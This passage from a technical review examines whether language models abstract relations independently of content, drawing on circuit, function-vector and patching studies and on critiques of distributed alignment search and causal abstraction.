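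For the negating word, the vectors restored about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. For scope, they restored between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, vector type and output format. The vectors that worked for negating words may not encode much about negation, because a vector that only favoured three possible answers would often be right.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest the models may have difficulty recognising a task whose answer is several words long, or inferring the concept of scope from examples. Answer length can't be the only problem, because GPT-J's vectors also had little effect when the answer was only the last word of the scope.

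With the examples present, the models had found the scope of every sentence counted here, so they must have computed something that the vectors did not convey. This may not have been a representation of scope, because in many sentences the scope runs from the negating word to the end, and copying the rest of the sentence gives the right answer. When asked to write out the scope, GPT-J was right 56.9% of the time with ten examples, hardly better than a simple baseline at 55.7%. Qwen was right 76.0% of the time, which is better evidence that it uses the structure of the sentence. But it was right only 32.6% of the time when asked for the last word, so whatever it represents about scope depends on the output format, as function vectors do in other tasks.

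## Content independence as the test of relational abstraction

From the ABA circuit, Yang and colleagues conclude that language models reason with abstract mechanisms and not just by statistical approximation. Their conclusion follows a general line of argument:

1. A system abstracts a relation only if it represents the relation in the same way whatever items the relation links.
2. Some circuits in language models contain such representations.
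3. Those circuits cause the models' answers.
4. Therefore, the answers rest on relational abstraction.

The argument is incomplete because a circuit may contain a representation that is the same for all items and yet cause the answer through something else in its output. The heads in the ABA circuit, for example, mostly encode roles but keep some information about the words. To complete the argument, one has to show that the part of the output that stays the same across items causes the answer. The table shows how some of the earlier findings bear on the argument.

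| Premise | Supported by | Weakened by |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction needs unvarying representations | Models that had tied tokens to one role failed when the roles were reversed (Li and Webb) | A model can find "Ann" in a list with a pointer that contains the word "Ann", and this works for any name (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) |
| Some circuits have them | Probes for the ABA rule work on entirely different words (Yang and colleagues) | The directions for "valid" and "true" overlap (Bertolazzi and colleagues) |
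| Those circuits cause the answers | Patching the rule signal from prompts with different words raises accuracy in three models (Wessel) | The heads that represent relations most consistently are not the ones with the largest causal effects (Opiełka and colleagues) |

Opiełka and colleagues use their result to argue against what they call the single-circuit hypothesis, which holds that representations that stay the same across formats are also the main drivers of in-context learning. Their evidence concerns relations between words, such as antonyms. In the ABA task, the symbolic induction heads had large causal effects, and their outputs reflected roles much more than words. But the ABA prompts all had the same format, so this was an easier test than the one concept vectors passed.

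### Four grades of content independence

Whether a mechanism counts as content-independent depends on what changes between one prompt and the next:

- New combinations of known tokens. Llama 3 had seen "paper" and "since" many times before it had to apply the ABA rule to them. Most of the evidence on rule induction is of this kind.
- New tokens. The standard transformers that Lazić and colleagues trained on logic problems failed as soon as a prompt contained one token that was absent from training.
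- New formats. Function vectors often fail when a question becomes multiple choice, while concept vectors carry over better. Gemma 2 could complete an analogy between two domains in one notation but not in a plainer one.
- New domains. Binding IDs taken from sentences about food also work in sentences about capital cities. By contrast, a head's importance for ABA rules is a poor guide to its importance for letter strings or verbal analogies.

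Meeting one of these grades doesn't guarantee meeting another. A network could compare tokens it has never seen and still fail when the separator between them changes. Binding IDs transfer between domains, but that doesn't show they would work with untrained tokens. A claim that a model has an abstract rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies under which of these changes the rule still works.

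### Representations, computations and causes

Suppose that $\pi$ replaces every word in a prompt $x$ with another, consistently, so that "paper" becomes "stone" wherever it appears. Let $z(x)$ be an internal representation and $f(x)$ the model's answer. Two different properties could then count as content independence:

$$z(\pi x) = z(x), \qquad f(\pi x) = \pi f(x)$$

The equation on the left describes an invariant representation, such as a signal for ABA that is the same for every set of words. The equation on the right describes an invariant computation, where the answer changes from "paper" to "stone" only because the words changed. Mathematicians call this property equivariance.

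A model can have either one without the other. An induction head that continues "lamp" with "fox" uses the same procedure for any words, but its output changes with the word it copies. The pointer that contains "Ann" is similar. The argument's opening premise is therefore too strict, because a system could apply a rule to any items without a separate, unvarying representation of the rule.

By contrast, the capital-city vector in GPT-2 Medium is the same for every country, but the computation as a whole depends on what the model already associates with each country.

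For relations such as "opposite of", no system could satisfy the equation on the right for every replacement, because an arbitrary token put in place of "clean" has no opposite. Arbitrary items are suitable for testing identity rules, but for relations between word meanings, one can test only whether the model represents the relation in the same way for all the words it knows.

Neither equation shows that $z$ causes the answer. To test this, one can take $z$ from an ABB prompt, insert it into an ABA prompt with no words in common, and check whether the model now applies ABB to the second prompt's words. Success would show that the signal is independent of the words and that the model uses it. Accuracy alone can't show this. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, models solved ordinary prompts almost perfectly whether or not swapping the rule signal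 changed their answers.

### The demand for symbols

The idea that real abstraction must be independent of content is much older than language models. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought has the systematicity that Yanaka and Yamamoto tested with negation. A symbol system guarantees systematicity because it builds "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" from the same parts by the same rules. The neural networks of the time did not guarantee it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that those networks were not viable models of the mind. Yang and colleagues cite Gary Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) for the further claim that human-like abstraction needs innate machinery for processing symbols.

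Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks have undermined this reasoning. Networks now combine familiar parts in new ways, an ability that was supposed to distinguish symbol systems. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. If a network can do this without built-in symbols, the same ability in people is no longer good evidence that human minds work with symbols.

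Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which is the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which is the representations and steps it uses. A rule such as ABA may describe the problem correctly even if nothing inside the system resembles the rule. They also note that modern networks acquire these abilities by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language and computer code.

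On this view, 95% accuracy on ABA prompts is evidence only about the computational level, while the circuit is evidence about the algorithmic level. Yang and colleagues think the circuit vindicates the old claim that abstract thought needs some form of symbol processing, but counts against the claim that this processing must be innate. Their position is compatible with that of Griffiths and colleagues, who say that support for symbols at the algorithmic level now has to come from new sources, which could include evidence that networks implement symbolic systems. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers.

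Li and Webb provide further evidence against innateness. Besides the ABA task, they trained networks to bind entities to attributes, and there too data diversity determined whether a binding-ID mechanism developed. Even plain MLPs showed a signature of this mechanism. But a signature is weaker evidence than a traced mechanism, so these results mainly show that a network can pass such tests without the transformer's design.

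*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) takes a middle position. It finds that many networks' representations have the form of a linearly transformed tensor product, which is a way to store symbols in vectors. In the basic version, one multiplies the vector for each item by a vector for its role and adds the results:

$$T = f_{\text{paper}}\, r_A^{\top} + f_{\text{since}}\, r_B^{\top}$$

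If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, then $T r_A = f_{\text{paper}}$, so multiplying $T$ by $r_A$ retrieves the item. The role vector is the same whatever fills the role. But if the role vectors overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, the result is $f_{\text{paper}} + 0.1 f_{\text{since}}$, which includes a small amount of the wrong item. The paper argues that networks implement symbol systems approximately rather than precisely, which allows errors of this kind.

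### People show content effects too

People would fail a strict test of content independence, because they show content effects too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the human brain may likewise process symbols only approximately. If so, content effects don't show that a person or a model lacks abstraction.

One reply is that people can set content aside when asked. Someone who at first rejects the argument concluding that dolphins live in the desert can replace "dolphins" with X and see that the conclusion follows. On this view, a system passes the test if it can ignore content when the task requires it, even if it doesn't always do so.

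The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't separate people from models very clearly. Experiments on this bias typically ask people to judge only whether the conclusion follows, yet belief still influences their answers. The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested also reduced the influence of content when they reasoned step by step. A fairer test would compare how far people and models can reduce the effect when given the same instructions and time to think.

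### Can a patch create the variable it finds?

The causal premise depends on experiments that overwrite activations. Because one component can encode several things, researchers sometimes overwrite only a subspace of its activations, such as a single direction. They can find the direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until overwriting the activations along it changes the model's answers as their hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't normally use it.

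They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output, because the output ignores $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the patch uses the information in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, a pathway that is otherwise inactive. The patch therefore only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

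Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on sentences that introduce Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect evidently didn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

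Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the removal test also rejects the correct direction in the tiny network. After removing the part of the $h_3$ direction that can't affect the output, patching gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the answer in only about 4% of cases, which they count as finding nothing.

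The reply shows that the removal test isn't reliable by itself, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. Patching either direction in the tiny network changes the output from 1 to 5, so we can't tell from the output which direction the network uses. The 4% figure isn't decisive either, because models often spread a signal over several components, none of which changes the answer alone. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where a single direction for the order of the names changed the answer in 70 to 75% of cases.

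This problem affects some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. Yang and colleagues patched the complete outputs of heads, so they couldn't have combined a used and an unused direction within one head. The 16-dimensional projection from the model that learned algebra with arbitrary symbols is more likely to have this problem, because the researchers trained the projection to produce the predicted answers.

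### When any network implements any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection concerning causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. To find that part, researchers use an invertible alignment map $\phi$, which translates the network's state $h$ into a form where each variable has its own coordinates. They replace one variable's coordinates with those from another input and translate back with $\phi^{-1}$.

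Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. They mainly assume that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any output. They also assume that there are countably many possible inputs and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

For example, if a layer's state identifies the whole prompt, a complex enough map can recover "iron seven iron, cloud left cloud, paper since", compute what the algorithm would answer after the change, and output a state that makes the network give that answer. The map has then done the reasoning that the researcher attributes to the network.

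Such maps can also be learned in practice. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% agreement between an algorithm and Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In another task, a network had to judge whether two pairs of items shared the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. With the most complex map, an untrained MLP agreed with the algorithm in over 80% of cases.

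### Restrictions that make the evidence count

An obvious restriction is to allow only simple maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, agreement under a linear map rose over training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a complex map gave nearly perfect agreement from the start. The linear map seems to track something the model had learned, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring simple maps.

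A model might also store variables in a nonlinear form that linear maps would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a nonlinear representation carrying a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but cited one in small recurrent networks. Linear maps can also mislead, since *Parasite Features* (2026) found that flexible ones can connect unrelated features, for instance by making a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

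*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition also requires each variable to have its own part of the network, with no overlap.

Researchers can also test the map itself for content independence by trying it on new items. A map trained by Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences with familiar names, but agreement was low when the names were new. Wu and colleagues likewise insist on training with many examples and testing on different ones. This would detect a map that had memorised its training items, but not every misleading direction. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates.

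It therefore helps to run the same procedure on an untrained network, and to trace which components write and read the proposed variable. Makelov and colleagues traced their direction in the residual stream and found that heads already known to signal the position of the repeated name wrote to it. The direction also closely matched the one to which the later name-copying heads were most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). Wessel provided part of this evidence for identity rules by disabling the retrieval heads in Gemma 2, which removed most of the effect of the ABA function vector. The vector therefore works mainly through the heads that the proposed circuit places after it.
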